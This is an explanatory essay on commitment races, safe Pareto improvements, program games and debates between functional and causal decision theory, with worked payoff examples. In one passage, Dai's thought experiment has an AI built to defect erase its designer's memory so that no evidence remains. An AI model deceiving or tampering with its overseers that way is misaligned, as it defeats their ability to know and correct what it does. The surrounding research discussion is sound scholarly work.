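This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that its counterpart stays flexible. The expected payoff is $9p$ from committing and $5p+(1-p)=1+4p$ from staying flexible, so committing is better when $p$ exceeds one fifth. If each player thinks the other has a 30% chance of being flexible, both commit and both get nothing. The game also has an equilibrium in which each player commits with probability 4/5.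 Both then commit 64% of the time, and each player's expected payoff is only 1.80.

The commitment helps only if it does not depend on the counterpart's claim. Suppose the agent plans to claim $9 but to drop to $1 if its counterpart also claims $9. A counterpart that knows this will claim $9. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. They could promise to withdraw clashing demands, but each might expect the other to exploit that promise by demanding more.

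Learning about the counterpart can therefore leave the agent worse off. If the agent investigates and discovers a fixed claim of $9, its best response is to claim $1. If it commits without looking, a counterpart that models it may discover a fixed claim instead. Kokotajlo expects agents to weigh this risk against the benefits of thinking longer, but still to commit much sooner than would be best for them as a group.

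Players can also clash without trying to exploit anyone. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose the second player has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution still gives each player $5, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first player $6.67 and the second $3.33. If each commits to the standard that favours it, their claims add up to $11.67, more than the $10 available, and both get nothing.

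Costly fights are fairly rare among people, which is some reason to doubt that races to commit matter much. Kokotajlo replies that a program can bind itself by altering its code, while people can rarely make lifelong commitments on a whim. He adds that concern for reputation may restrain powerful agents less than it restrains people, but he is not certain that the problem is big.

### Moving first without acting first

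A player can move first in this sense even if it acts later. Suppose one player seals its claim in an envelope on Monday, and the other makes its claim on Friday without opening the envelope. If the Monday player predicted that the Friday player would claim $9 and therefore wrote $1, the Friday player has in effect moved first, because the Monday player took the $9 claim as given. Kokotajlo describes each agent as learning about the others on its own timeline and giving way to the commitments it has learned about so far.

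A player can learn about such a commitment just by thinking. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, points out that even a rough guess about the counterpart, or some thought about its incentives, can reveal what it is likely to demand. An agent that vaguely expects its counterpart to back down might commit at once, worried that further thought would change its mind.

One commenter on Soto's post doubted that such agents could race. The commenter argued that an agent working out its decision only discovers what its procedure was always going to return, so neither agent decides first. Soto replied that neither agent knows those outputs in advance. A race can start if an agent believes that its output, or even the way it reasons, makes some response from its counterpart more likely. An agent has no reason to race if it thinks its counterpart's choice is completely independent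 of its own. So the belief that one's choice affects what others predict, which supports cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, can encourage conflict in the demand game.

### Whether updateless agents escape

An updateless agent seems to have no reason to commit before learning what its counterpart has done, because the information doesn't weaken its bargaining position. Yudkowsky, replying to Soto, says that being updateless does not mean refusing to learn. The agent can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. In the demand game, it can find out that its counterpart has committed to $9 and still refuse to settle for $1, if refusing was part of the best policy.

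DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts part of this argument. He grants that such an agent could avoid commitments that are merely ill-considered if it can convince others that it really is updateless, which he thinks is a big assumption. For example, an agent that adopted one impartial standard of fairness only because it had not thought of another could later do what a wiser version of its past self would have chosen.

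But the agent's policy must still determine whether its claim depends on its counterpart's. If both policies make the claims independent, the players again choose simultaneously, as in the first table. The more each expects the other to be flexible, the more reason it has to commit, and DiGiovanni sees no guarantee that their expectations will be compatible.

Soto makes a similar point about priors, the probabilities an agent starts with. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best according to its prior, but this rule doesn't determine what the prior should be. In the demand game, an agent with a prior of 10% that its counterpart is flexible stays flexible, and one with a prior of 30% commits. Two updateless agents with priors of 30% can therefore both commit and get nothing, even though each follows its theory correctly. Exact copies that know they are copies avoid this because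 they compare getting 5 each with getting 0 each, but agents that reason differently don't have this protection.

Soto argues that an agent can't solve the problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depended on the information, a counterpart could still exploit it, and if it didn't, the agent would have made it from its prior after all. A commenter suggests that agents should update on what they calculate but not on what they observe, which would never discourage them from thinking. Soto doubts that every agent would give up the advantage of ignoring some calculations. The commenter would accept losing to agents that keep that advantage.

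Greater intelligence may not be enough for agents to coordinate, although some people expect sufficiently intelligent agents to find a way. More capable bargainers may find better ways to cooperate and better ways to take a little more than their share. Soto compares this with Go, where getting better makes it easier to beat a human but not a copy of oneself, because the copy improves too.

DiGiovanni raises a related objection to graded refusal, which protects an agent from counterparts that adapt to its policy. To avoid exploitation, the agent doesn't let its own policy depend on its counterpart's, so it can't be confident that its counterpart will adapt either. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more counterparts will accept fair demands than unfair ones, but he objects to treating this as guaranteed.

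Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea. He is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

### Making a clash cheaper

Players that cannot agree on a division may still agree to make disagreement less harmful. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed this idea in their 2022 work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how a game is played that leave no player worse off, however the players would have played the original. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the idea grew out of surrogate goals, which Oesterheld proposed in 2016. An agent with a surrogate goal treats threats against something harmless as seriously as threats against what it really values. The hope is that others will then threaten the harmless thing, so that a threat they carry out does little damage.

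In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, players send representatives to play for them and can jointly change the representatives' instructions. Suppose two representatives bargain over $10, and each can bring a lawyer. If only one brings a lawyer, that one gets the whole $10. If both bring lawyers and both insist on $9, they go to court, which costs each player $10. Bringing a lawyer and staying flexible is always better than coming without one, because it yields at least $1 instead of nothing against a representative with a lawyer, and $10 instead of at most $9 against a representative without one. So by default, both bring lawyers.

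The players can instead tell their representatives to leave the lawyers at home but to bargain exactly as if they had brought them.

| Representatives' choices | With lawyers | Without lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay flexible | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Only the first insists | 9, 1 | 9, 1 |
| Only the second insists | 1, 9 | 1, 9 |
| Both insist | −10, −10 | 0, 0 |

The argument assumes that representatives never choose a strictly dominated option, so removing such options doesn't change how they play. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale on which each player's payoffs are measured. The new instructions give the representatives the same game as before under different names, so they make the same choices. Nobody ends up worse off, and both players save $10 if both representatives insist.

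The players do not have to agree on what would otherwise have happened. A player that expects to get $9 by insisting would reject an even split, but it can accept the new instructions because it still gets $9 if it is right and loses less if it is wrong.

However, the representatives must continue to bargain as though each side would lose 10 in a clash. With lawyers, insisting is better only if the probability that the counterpart is flexible exceeds 11/15, or about 73%. If the representatives respond to the payoffs without lawyers, this threshold falls to 20%. Suppose both sides randomise in the same way, as in the equilibrium of the demand game. Each player then expects about 3.93 with lawyers. Without lawyers, each expects 4.64 if the representatives choose as before, but only 1.80 if they adjust to the new payoffs. Making conflict less damaging can therefore hurt both players if they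 respond by demanding more.

Even if their representatives are reliable, the players might give them more aggressive instructions from the start because they expect a safe Pareto improvement to make any conflict less harmful. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* lists how to prevent this as an open problem.

### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) asked whether players would choose such improvements for themselves. In their model, each player submits the program that looks best given its beliefs about the other's program, and those beliefs may be wrong. In one example, the players are arranging a meeting. Each prefers a different time slot, both would accept a third, and they do not meet if they choose different slots.

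| Slots chosen | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 might expect player 2's program to give way to a program that always chooses slot 1, and otherwise to choose slot 2. Player 1 then does best to submit "always slot 1". If player 2 reasons the same way and submits "always slot 2", both get 0. Reading each other's programs does not help, because each player had to choose its program before seeing the other's.

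A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program as its default and adds a second chance:

1. It checks whether the counterpart's program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default program.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. It looks up the outcome that it would accept instead, which must leave both players at least as well off.
4. If both programs name the same replacement, it plays its part in that outcome. Otherwise, it takes the action its default program would have taken.

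If both programs replace any clash with slot 3, each player gets 1 instead of 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume each player is certain that offering to renegotiate won't weaken its position. Under this assumption, the counterpart's program treats a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat the default program inside it, unless the two programs agree on a replacement. Adding renegotiation therefore never lowers a player's expected payoff. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a player chooses to renegotiate when its expected payoff is the same either way.

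The players still have to name the same replacement, so they could clash again. In a more flexible version, each program lists all the replacements it would accept. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning that no other outcome there is better for one player without being worse for the other. After a clash over the meeting, each player can accept any outcome that gives the other at most 1. Slot 3 is on both lists, so they meet then.

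Player 1 can safely list slot 3 because player 2 gets no more from it than from giving way and accepting slot 1, so player 2 gains no new reason to hold out. But player 1's list has to depend on player 2's. If player 1 always listed slot 3, the rule might choose it when the players would otherwise have settled on something better for player 1.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee them a minimum payoff, the lowest they get in any efficient outcome of the whole game. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes include slots 1 and 2, so the minimum is 1 for each player. The theorem also assumes that each player is certain that if it adds safe outcomes like slot 3 to its list, the counterpart's list will change only by gaining safe outcomes of the same kind. The shared rule must also never leave anyone worse off when the lists gain outcomes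 at least as good for both players.

No higher minimum can be guaranteed in general, because players' beliefs can leave them at this level even after repeated renegotiation. If two players can divide $10 however they like, one efficient outcome gives all of it to the other player, so the guaranteed minimum is $0. That is better than losing $10 in court, but no better than a clash in the demand game.

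The assumptions about beliefs may also fail. DiGiovanni's 2023 post considers a similar procedure in which players make gradually less favourable counteroffers until their offers meet. A player that expects its counterpart to back down anyway may refuse to take part, because the counterpart might demand more once it knows a clash will be mild. To reassure that player, the counterpart would have to show that it would have made the same demand had it not expected the procedure. This is a claim about what its decision procedure would have returned given different beliefs, and DiGiovanni thinks it may be hard to verify.

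### Promises that others can check afterwards

Changing a representative's instructions works only if the other side can tell how the representative will reason. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, looked for safe Pareto improvements that need only promises about behaviour. Anyone who watches the game can later check whether the players kept these promises, so courts or concern for reputation could enforce them.

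One of their methods is a token game. In their example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. Each can announce its claim or send its navy. Each can also claim the whole seaway instead of the disputed part, but this option is strictly dominated. If both expect to get close to 5 by sending their navies, no agreement can satisfy both, because their payoffs add up to at most 7 in any outcome.

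Each country writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper instead of acting directly, and they reveal their choices at the same time. They have promised in advance to carry out a particular lottery over real outcomes for each pair of choices. The table gives the average payoffs.

| Choices | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first chooses navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
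| Only the second chooses navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both choose navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

An original payoff of $v$ becomes $0.6v+2$, so the countries face the same strategic problem on a better scale. If both write "navy", for example, they can toss a coin between joint control and war, which gives −4 on average. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for this outcome, which does not fit their formula.) If only the first writes "navy", the lottery includes outcomes in which both countries claim the whole seaway. Neither would do that by default, but those outcomes have the highest total payoff.

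Sauerberg and Oesterheld also studied promises not to take certain actions. Deciding whether such promises can produce a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, so no known method solves large cases quickly. They found an efficient method for token games with lotteries. If all players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, a safe Pareto improvement exists whenever default play could end in an inefficient outcome.

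### How often safe Pareto improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, tested how often these methods work. They generated 350,000 two-player games, 50,000 of each size from three to nine actions per player, with every payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1. After removing strictly dominated actions, they searched each game for several kinds of improvement. They also let players promise to burn money (give up some of their own payoff) or to pay each other.

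| Method | Games with an improvement | Games where only one player can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 0% |
| New instructions for representatives | 6.4% | 0% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 2.6% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% |

Payments make a large difference, but in 71% of the games where they produce an improvement, only one player can gain. Because the payoffs are random, the results are weak evidence of how often improvements exist in real disputes, where the possible outcomes are not arbitrary. They are more useful for comparing the methods with each other.

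Another method works in almost any game where some outcomes have a lower total payoff than others. The players promise to always make the total as high as possible, but to pay away whatever a clash would have destroyed. Before they play, they sell an outsider the right to receive this payment. In the demand game, the buyer gets $10 if the claims clash, so a buyer who expects a clash 64% of the time would pay up to $6.40. If the players share this equally, each expects $1.80 from the game and $3.20 from the sale, or $5 in total. A clash still costs them as much as before, so they have no reason to bargain differently. The players must not learn the price before they play, because they could infer from it how likely the buyer thinks a clash is.

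### The larger share

None of these methods settles who gets the larger share. Safe Pareto improvements work because they leave that question to the original bargaining. In the dispute with lawyers, a player that would have got $9 still gets $9, and the other player still gets $1. So each player has as much reason as before to commit first.

Players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied games where both players could gain but preferred different improvements. With token games and payments, a player got on average only 8.6% of its largest possible gain under its counterpart's favourite improvement. With new instructions for representatives, it got 46%, but such disagreements arose in only 0.2% of all games. If players agreed to use the Nash bargaining solution, they would get 62% and 82% of their largest possible gains, respectively. If they don't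 agree, each could try to commit to its favourite improvement before the other does.

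## Whether cooperation needs a new decision theory

The theorems about FairBot and its relatives establish that agents able to read each other's programs can cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. People often conflate this with the claim that a rational agent chooses the output of its decision procedure, and counts whatever depends on that output among the consequences. The theorems give little support to that second claim.

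### Choosing a program and choosing an act

A player in a program game chooses when it submits its program. The counterpart's program then reads the text and responds, which is an ordinary causal effect. Suppose a causal theorist thinks that the counterpart has submitted FairBot with probability $f$, CooperateBot with probability $h$, and otherwise DefectBot. The available programs are worth

$$\text{FairBot: } 2f+2h\qquad \text{DefectBot: } 3h\qquad \text{PrudentBot: } 2f+3h$$

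FairBot is better than DefectBot when $f$ exceeds half of $h$, and PrudentBot is at least as good as either. A causal theorist can work this out without logical counterfactuals. Once the programs are running, FairBot may cooperate where a causal theorist choosing afresh would defect, but no one makes a choice at that stage.

DiGiovanni makes the same point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. An agent that follows causal decision theory can commit to cooperate conditionally, whether its program compares source code, searches for proofs or runs simulations.

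*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) directly compares the two ways of choosing a program. In a dictator game, one player decides alone how to share a sum of money. Here the players' strategies are visible to each other, and some of their writers are altruists. An altruist can look for the best reply to everyone else's strategies, or can ask, as a functional theorist would, what all altruists like them should submit. Both methods favour strategies that are generous only under certain conditions.

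### Where the theories still disagree

A causal agent gains from a commitment only if the commitment can affect what the counterpart does. The theories can therefore still disagree when the agent had no chance to commit, when the counterpart can't see the agent's code, or when the counterpart made its prediction before the agent first thought about the problem.

Yudkowsky gave an example of the last case in the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*. At 7 a.m., a causal agent that can rewrite itself realises that it will meet predictors later in the day. It rewrites itself to act as a timeless agent would towards any predictor that inspects its code after 7 a.m., because the new code will cause those predictions. If a predictor looked at 6:59, the agent still takes both boxes. Yudkowsky thinks it would be common sense to ignore the cut-off, but he grants that causal decision theory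 contains no such common sense.

Soares has argued that these cases are everywhere, because people reveal how they make decisions through their faces and manner. For example, a job candidate who is going to be bold already looks confident to the interviewer. DiGiovanni replies that resolving to be bold causes the confident look, so a causal theorist can recommend making that resolution. A candidate who notices that they are acting shyly can't undo the impression by suddenly being bold. DiGiovanni also doubts that agents who take one box will outcompete the rest, since causal agents can commit to taking one box in problems they foresee, and some learning algorithms end up behaving like causal theorists in Newcomb-like problems.

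A defender might say that a functional agent can cooperate on the spot, without having to foresee anything. DiGiovanni answers that an agent who adopted the theory earlier had in effect committed earlier, and that one who adopts it now needs a reason to think its procedure is linked to its counterpart's. This answer works well for strangers but less well for exact copies that meet unexpectedly, because they are linked whether or not either has ever made a commitment.

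### Two designers with hidden code

Dai raised a harder puzzle in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Two skilled people each design an AI. The AIs separately face problems such as Newcomb's and Counterfactual Mugging, then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, with neither able to see the other's code. Each designer receives their AI's total score.

For the solo problems, both designers want an updateless AI. But in the final game, neither designer's code can affect what the other AI does. If the designers would defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma themselves, each will want to add an exception making its AI defect in this game. Dai took the need for an exception as a sign that the theory was unfinished. He considered a rule that needs no exception, under which the AI responds to each input with the answer its creator would have written for it in an unlimited table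 when creating the AI. If a causal decision theorist built an AI on this rule, it would take one box in Newcomb's problem and pay in Counterfactual Mugging, but defect in the final game.

Yudkowsky replied that Dai was already treating the designers' choices as linked. Anyone who predicts that skilled designers will all defect is guessing, without reading any code, that their reasoning will lead to much the same output in each case. A timeless agent cooperates only if its cooperating makes the counterpart's cooperation sufficiently more likely.

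Dai answered with a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky convinces every designer but one to build an AI that cooperates. The holdout pretends to agree but builds an AI that defects, and the AI then alters its designer's memory so no evidence remains. If nobody can tell the AIs apart, the defector always does better than a cooperator by 1.

Yudkowsky's reply still applies if enough designers think alike. Suppose a proportion $u$ of designers, including the one now deliberating, will all decide the same way, and the rest have already decided. Then $u$ takes the place of the probability of a shared procedure, so cooperating is better only when $u$ exceeds one third, however many of the others build cooperators. Dai argued that it would be better to build a defector if few designers were undecided in the way he was, but he added that the proportion is unknown. The theory doesn't provide an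 estimate, and both he and Yudkowsky would leave it to the AIs.

### Being the right kind of agent

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, objects to the theory's verdicts even where the links are clear. His main case concerns a person with a ruinous secret who can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1 once. Functional decision theory tells the person to refuse. The argument against refusing has these steps:

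1. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions very reliably but not perfectly, so even someone who always refuses may receive a demand.
2. This person has received one, and is certain never to be in a similar situation again. Refusing therefore won't deter anybody.
3. Paying costs $1, and refusing brings ruin.
4. People who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, but this person can no longer get that benefit.
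5. A rational choice depends only on what the options can still bring about.
6. The person should therefore pay.

A functional decision theorist can accept the first four steps and reject the fifth. Schwarz calls refusal insane but admits that neither side can prove its judgement "from neutral premises".

Schwarz also disputes the claim that functional agents do better. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Functional agents do better only if one also counts how rarely they are blackmailed. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count this. Even then, the result depends on the environment, since someone might set out to punish functional agents.

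In another of his cases, a man knows having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. A man who follows the theory therefore has children, and his life is worse than a causal theorist's would be.

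A commenter replied that a refuser could never receive the demand from a perfect predictor, and that with a merely reliable one, refusers lose less often than they gain. Schwarz had a reliable predictor in mind. He accepts that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population, but he would rather test a theory on a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them. He can't prove his test is the right one, but averaging over a population, as the commenter does, is no more neutral.

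Schwarz suggests building a successful agent by changing what it wants. A proud causal agent that would rather be ruined than give in will refuse to pay. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs the agent 1 and gives the counterpart 3, so a causal agent will cooperate if it gives the counterpart's payoff more than a third of the weight of its own. Changing the agent's goals may be all an engineer needs, but it replaces the original problem with an easier one, because the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma are supposed to include everything the players care about.

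### A bomb in the box

MacAskill's case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* has higher stakes. An agent, the last person in the universe, must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if they take that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if it predicted the agent would take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times, and it left a note saying it predicted Right.

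Functional decision theory recommends Left because an agent whose procedure returns "Left" almost certainly finds no bomb there and saves $100, while one whose procedure returns "Right" almost certainly pays. Judged in advance, Left is the better policy unless the agent would pay more than about $10^{26}$ dollars to avoid burning to death. But this agent can see the bomb, and MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs requires an agent that is certain what each option will yield to take the one that yields most, which here is Right.

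In the comments, Demski rejects the principle. He judges a choice by its expected value before the agent learns which case it is in, using the probabilities that define the problem. On this view, complaining about the bomb is like calling a bet at excellent odds irrational because it lost. He adds that anyone posing a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it, since this determines which policy does best. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* similarly treats the predictor as another player, and the bomb as the old question of whether to pay a blackmailer.

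The comparison with a bet explains why Left was a good policy. It doesn't quite explain why the agent should stick to it, because a gambler can't withdraw a losing bet, whereas this agent can still take Right.

Dai, also in the comments, finds the case ambiguous about whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If it didn't, an updateless agent can take Left when Left is empty and Right when the bomb is there, which removes the problem. If it did, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. A person who cares only about what happens to this copy of themselves would then take Right, since a simulation loses nothing by doing so. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utilities apply to whole histories of the world, without marking any one person as "me". Dai thinks this could be a defect in a theory for humans, though not in one for designing AI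 systems.

MacAskill also argues that Yudkowsky and Soares beg the question when they claim that functional agents get the most utility. They sometimes measure utility over an agent's life, sometimes over many repetitions of one problem, and sometimes across worlds the agent isn't in. Causal and evidential theorists define expected utility differently, and each theory does best by its own definition.

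Demski answers by defining success as expected value under the prior. MacAskill objects that someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since learned that they prefer hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that choosing hummus also meets this standard, because the policy "choose whichever I turn out to like" has higher expected value under the prior than "always choose avocado". This reply shows that the standard isn't absurd, but a causal theorist still has no reason to adopt it.

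Demski has a better argument, based on an asymmetry between the theories. A causal agent choosing a procedure for later problems would often choose functional decision theory, while a functional agent would keep its own theory. This is a real advantage, but the causal agent in Yudkowsky's example chooses a procedure with a cut-off at 7 a.m. Dai's exceptionless rule also seems to endorse itself, although a causal theorist's version defects when code is hidden. Self-endorsement therefore doesn't single out functional decision theory.

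### Keeping commitments one would have made

Both sides agree that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing blackmail. This suggests a conciliatory reading of the theory, on which an agent should do what it would have committed to doing if it had had the chance before the prediction. On this reading, someone who refuses to pay the $1 is following a plan that was worth having. They needn't believe that refusing now brings about the best result or that they can change the past.

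MacAskill favours a view close to this, which he calls global causal decision theory. It evaluates characters and rules as well as acts. Defecting can then be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but if others can tell what sort of person one is, the right sort to be is one who cooperates.

The conciliatory reading gives up the claim that refusing is the rational act in the sense causal theorists care about. The theory becomes an account of which plans to make and keep, so it no longer competes with theirs. This reading is also open to the reply that the agent never made a commitment. When a commenter said that a selfish agent facing the bomb would have wanted to bind itself to Left, Dai pointed out that the agent could reply that it never did, and he wasn't sure how to answer that.

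A more serious problem is that the advice depends on who is imagined making the commitment. A causal agent would commit to paying the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker. But it would not commit to taking one box if the prediction was made earlier, at 6:59, and in Dai's puzzle it would commit to defecting. To get the functional theorist's answers in these cases, the imagined earlier self must already treat its choice as determining what other agents' procedures return. So the reading makes updatelessness easier to accept, but it can't justify cooperation between agents that can't influence each other.

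### Changing the equilibrium concept

Game theorists can instead keep the rule of maximising expected utility and change what counts as an equilibrium. Spohn (2003) took this route in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, after defending two-boxing for more than twenty years. In a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices are independent. Spohn's dependency equilibria, which Treutlein adopted, allow any joint probability distribution over those choices, as long as every action a player might take has the highest expected payoff for that player, conditional on taking it.

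In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player cooperates with probability $x$, and let $b$ be the probability that the agent cooperates while its counterpart defects. By symmetry, $b$ is also the probability of the reverse. The conditional payoffs are

$$E(\text{cooperate})=2-\frac{3b}{x}\qquad E(\text{defect})=\frac{3b}{1-x}$$

If both actions have positive probability, the two payoffs must be equal, which gives $b=\tfrac23x(1-x)$. Each player then expects $2x$.

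| Chance that each player cooperates | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In some other equilibria, the players cooperate with different probabilities and their payoffs add up to 2. No dependency equilibrium gives either player more than the 2 each gets from mutual cooperation.

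When both players are certain to cooperate, defecting has probability zero, so the payoff conditional on defecting is undefined. Spohn handles this by approaching the equilibrium through distributions in which every outcome has a nonzero probability. Mutual cooperation qualifies because, under some of these distributions, the counterpart's probability of cooperating given that the agent defects is at most two thirds. For such cases, *Dependency equilibria* (2024) proposes two alternative definitions, and *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes that a slightly stricter definition would exclude some Nash equilibria.

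Robert Aumann's older correlated equilibrium also lets the players' choices depend on each other, for instance through a mediator who privately tells each player what to do. But a player considering disobedience assumes that disobeying wouldn't change what the other does, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. In a dependency equilibrium, a player's expectations about the other change with its own action.

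Spohn explains how two players' acts can depend on each other without causing each other. He separates an act from the decision behind it, which may come much earlier and have other effects, including on what a counterpart expects. The two acts can then depend on each other because they share causes, as two symptoms of one illness do. He thinks rational players should see their decisions as entangled in this way even if they have never communicated, and that a causal decision theorist can accept this picture.

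In a dialogue at the end of the paper, Spohn raises the obvious objection that a prisoner entangled with another could break away, defect, and do better. He calls this the hardest question of all. He answers that if one person can be committed simply by seeing that commitment is rational, perhaps two people can be committed jointly. He then falls back on the weaker claim that players may see their situation this way. For prisoners who can't communicate, it is hard to see what would entangle their decisions unless they already reasoned alike, and the definition doesn't specify when they do. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, and two players who each regard the other's choice as independent of their own have no reason to leave it.
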